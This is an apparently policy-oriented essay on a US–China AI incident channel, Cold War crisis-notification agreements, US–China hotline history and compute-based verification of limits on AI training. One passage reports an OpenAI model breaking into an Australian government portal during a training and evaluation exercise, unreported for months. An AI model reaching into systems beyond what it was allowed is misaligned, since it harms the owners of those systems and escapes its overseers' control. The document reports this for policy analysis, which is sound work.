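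Each month the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts it finalised the previous month, with the legal authority for each. It must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. These rules cover a non-binding text if one could reasonably expect it to have a "significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about it in writing. To judge the impact, officials consider factors including the text's importance to relations with the other country and the public's interest in it.

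The incident channel seems to meet this test, since it concerns relations with China and attracted wide coverage. If officials decide that it took effect when the White House announced it on 25 September, they should publish the text by late January 2027. But they could argue that matching sentences in two press documents are not an "instrument" they have to report, or that the promise will not take effect until the channel opens.

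The law also exempts non-binding texts made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Some legal scholars suspect that this exemption covers many texts. According to the Xinhua list, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which the exemption would probably cover. It would not obviously cover the AI channel, which Treasury and trade officials negotiated. The State Department has not always treated texts on military AI as exempt, since it has reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

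The agreement that Trump and Bessent say the presidents reached in Shenzhen is harder to classify. The law requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but it has no such rule for non-binding ones, and the Congressional Research Service thinks courts might read the omission as deliberate. A senior opposition member could still request any text. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee made such a request in April 2025 about an arrangement to detain deported people in El Salvador, and the administration later handed over the diplomatic notes. A similar letter about Shenzhen might at least establish whether a text exists. According to AsiaOne, the agreement Bessent described also involved "other safeguards", which nobody has listed publicly.

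### Four agreements from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, but they gradually agreed on detailed rules for avoiding accidental war.

| Agreement | Event that creates a duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A message from the other leader | Prompt delivery |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained nuclear incident, or an unidentified object on missile warning systems | Immediately |
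| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft | 3 to 5 days ahead |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead |

The hotline agreement was the least demanding of the binding agreements. Neither leader had to use the hotline, but each government had to keep its part working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963). An annex specified teletype machines at both ends, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and who would pay for what. The White House announcement called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward" (Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*). The AI incident channel is less defined than the hotline was, because neither government has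 yet named the office at its end.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union took on a duty to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty also applied if warning systems detected unidentified objects or if something interfered with those systems. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) also makes the hotline the main means of sending urgent messages. The word "unexplained" is especially useful because it obliges a government to notify the other before it knows what has happened. With an AI incident, officials may need days to work out whether a model malfunctioned or somebody ordered an attack.

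The 1972 agreement worked at a lower level, between captains and pilots. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), they had to use agreed signals to show their intentions, for example before launching aircraft, and to warn ships of submarines exercising nearby. Governments also had to broadcast warnings to mariners days ahead of dangerous activities, but did not have to say what the danger was.

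These agreements still left gaps. The 1971 text required advance notice of a missile launch only if the missile would leave national territory in the direction of the other country, and the 1972 text covered launches only as a hazard at sea. Seventeen years after the first text, the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) required, in a single sentence, that the two governments give notice of all launches of long-range ballistic missiles, from land or submarines.

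The 1971 and 1988 agreements both took effect on signature, without a US Senate vote. A US president could probably make an agreement on AI incidents binding in the same way, although lawyers dispute how far a president can do this without support from a statute or an earlier treaty.

### The same clause for an AI incident

The central sentence of the 1988 agreement specifies the event that triggers the duty, the deadline, the content of the message and the office that receives it. The right-hand column illustrates what those items might look like for AI. Neither government has proposed this version.

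| Item | Missile launches, 1988 | AI incidents, illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine | A government learns that an AI model run from its territory has, without its authorisation, broken into a computer system in the other country |
| Deadline | At least 24 hours before the launch | Within 24 hours of learning this, even if the cause is unknown |
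| Content | Planned date, launch area and area of impact | Time of discovery, type of system affected, whether the model is still active, and steps taken to stop it |
| Recipient | The other side's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | A named office, staffed day and night, that must confirm receipt within an hour |

A government can give advance notice of a planned missile launch but not of an AI accident, so the deadline in the illustration runs from when the government learns of the accident, which may be late. An OpenAI model got into an Australian government portal in June 2026 during what EconoTimes describes as an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government can't warn its rival about an accident that its own companies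 have not reported, so a duty on governments to warn each other would need a matching duty on companies to report accidents to their own governments.

The two sides would also want to protect secrets. Under the 1988 agreement, a government announcing a launch from a submarine has to name only the quadrant of the ocean or the body of water, which gives little help to anyone hunting the submarine. The AI clause similarly leaves out the model's name and the weakness it exploited.

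The words "without its authorisation" exclude deliberate hacking, since neither government would report its own spies. A government could therefore call an attack an accident, or stay silent and hope nobody traced it. Missile notifications are harder to abuse because the other side's satellites can detect the launch. Still, if both governments routinely reported accidents, an unreported intrusion would look more suspicious than it does now. This might discourage attacks, but it might also lead one government to mistake an accident the other had not noticed for an attack.

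Even a carefully written trigger misses important cases. It would not cover the chatbot error that nearly led American troops to board a Chinese cargo ship, because the model did not break into anything. The governments would need a second clause, like one in the 1971 agreement, letting either side ask the other for information about an unexplained event.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommends starting with "selective sharing", in which officials discuss a few worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, before they negotiate over what each side must disclose (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). This would be quicker to arrange than a disclosure requirement and would show each side which incidents the other takes seriously. But each side is least likely to volunteer embarrassing incidents, which are the ones where a requirement would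 help most.

China has already accepted a similar binding duty. Like the United States, it belongs to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. If an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, a member must notify the countries at risk without delay and tell them when and where it happened. China therefore has no objection in principle to reporting accidents, at least where other countries could detect the radiation anyway.

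### How US–China crisis lines have worked

The rule about confirming receipt exists because earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have often failed when one side called. The two governments opened a hotline between their presidents in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week.

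The two defence ministries have had their own phone line since 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused. The Chinese ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended several kinds of military talks, and it agreed to restore them only at the Woodside summit in November 2023.

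The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officers generally need political approval before they can speak to a foreign counterpart in a crisis, and leaders may want time to settle their own position first. Beijing also tends to treat talks as a favour it can withdraw to show anger. Some Chinese strategists also argue that a reliable line of communication would make American forces bolder near China's coast.

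Contacts between the two countries have gone better when they were planned and nobody had yet been hurt. In October 2020 the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley assured Li that none was coming, and later described the call to Congress. Li took the call, but because it was arranged in advance, it is weak evidence that a duty officer would answer an unplanned call at night.

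An AI channel might avoid some of these problems if technical staff ran it and used it every week for minor matters. Its present design suggests it won't, because the most senior trade negotiators agreed to it and it depends on good relations between the presidents. Beijing could easily suspend it after a new chip rule or another dispute over Taiwan, and the September text doesn't require Beijing to answer messages.

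### What a limit on AI development would need

Reporting accidents does not restrict what anyone builds. To limit AI development, governments would have to choose something to count and a way to check the count. Cold War negotiators counted missile silos and submarines, which satellites could photograph. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so most researchers propose counting the computing power used to train it.

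The number of operations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the seconds they run, times the share of their capacity they use. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40 per cent of capacity, the total is 10,000 × 990 trillion × 2.6 million × 0.4, or about 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran one training job can therefore put an upper limit on the number of operations it used.

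The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, used this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. The cluster in the example above would pass it in three days, since its H200 chips calculate as fast as H100s.

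Researchers have proposed three main ways to check such limits.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Governments trace each advanced chip from the factory to a declared data centre | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the records began |
| Inspections and informants | Inspectors visit sites and interview staff, and employees can report violations safely | Secret sites, and staff who are afraid to talk |
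| Hardware | Features inside chips, or devices attached to them, record how companies use them | Much of the technology does not exist yet |

Both countries would have to provide the records. The US government knows a good deal about where American chips go, but only the Chinese government could supply a reliable count of Chinese-designed chips.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, so some proposals add a spot check. A company would save regular snapshots of a model during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which it could not alter later. The inspectors would then pick some stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers that both governments trust, and see whether the results match. If the company has lied about 5 per cent of the stretches and the inspectors repeat 60, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95^60, or about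 5 per cent. Inspectors can therefore catch a fairly small lie with a small sample, but only on chips the company has declared, because the sample would not include training in a hidden data centre.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips by combining six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still catch a violation. But the paper warns that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating, and that governments could abuse such powerful monitoring tools.

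Methods that depend on chips would be particularly hard for these two countries to use. Beijing has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, so it would be very unlikely to accept an American-designed monitor in its data centres, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one. The two governments would have to design the device together or let each side take samples apart, and neither has publicly proposed doing either.

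Any fixed limit would also weaken over time. Better training methods let a company reach the same ability with fewer operations, so it will be able to train a stronger model with 10^24 operations in 2028 than in 2026. The institute's draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is far harder to track than chips. The institute acknowledges that technical progress could undermine its plan and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

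### A modest exchange or verified limits?

Many specialists who follow the talks think the two governments should not try to set limits for now. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander argued that the AI Dialogue should be a series of frequent meetings between technical experts, not a negotiation aimed at a treaty or even shared norms. The experts would compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as cyber attacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. After hearing what the other had learned, each country would take whatever steps it found worthwhile, rather than adopt precautions in return for something. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

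James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require. In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also favours practical cooperation on safety alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without an official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

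Others want more from the talks. McGuire, the former White House official, thinks the goal should be agreements that constrain China's AI development and place modest constraints on the United States. The technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and military escalation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest, believing that only a verified halt would prevent disaster.

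The disagreement is largely about where the danger comes from. If laboratories cause accidents because they don't know how to test their models, exchanging testing methods will help, because each country gains from safer models whatever the other does. If laboratories take risks because they fear losing a race, better information may not change their behaviour. A company that knows how dangerous its next model is may still release it if it expects a rival to release one first. Holding back then puts a country at a disadvantage unless the other does the same, so each will want proof that the other has.

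Both causes are probably at work, so the modest exchange is worthwhile but addresses only part of the danger. It could also produce some of the data that Lewis finds missing, for example by showing whether the two countries' tests give similar results for the same model. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, find that governments often prefer softer agreements, and uncertainty is a common reason. A government is reluctant to be bound by a rule when it doesn't know how burdensome the rule will be in five years, and AI is harder to predict than most technologies.

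The US and China have little chance of agreeing to a verified limit on AI for now, because Trump opposes global AI regulation and Xi has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### When non-binding texts change conduct

Some promises without legal force have had large effects. In the autumn of 1991, George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons from service. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections. The US government later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and without inspections neither side could settle the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union also largely observed the limits of their 1979 arms treaty, SALT II, for several years, although the United States never ratified it.

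Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can also prepare the way for law by shaping what governments do and expect of each other. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for example, was mainly a statement of aspirations, but governments later turned much of it into binding treaties.

The Helsinki Final Act is the most useful precedent for the AI Dialogue. In it, governments agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. They had no legal duty to do so, but the numbers were exact, and anyone could see whether a government had given notice on time. In 1986, in another text that was not a treaty, the same governments lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and let each other send inspectors.

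China has done something similar at least once. On 25 September 2024 it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time in decades, and the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice. China has no agreement with the United States like the one of 1988, so Beijing evidently saw an advantage in giving a warning that it was not required to give. The two governments could likewise publish the names of the offices on the AI incident channel, a deadline and a list of reportable events without negotiating a treaty. Outsiders could then begin to check whether the governments kept to what they had published.
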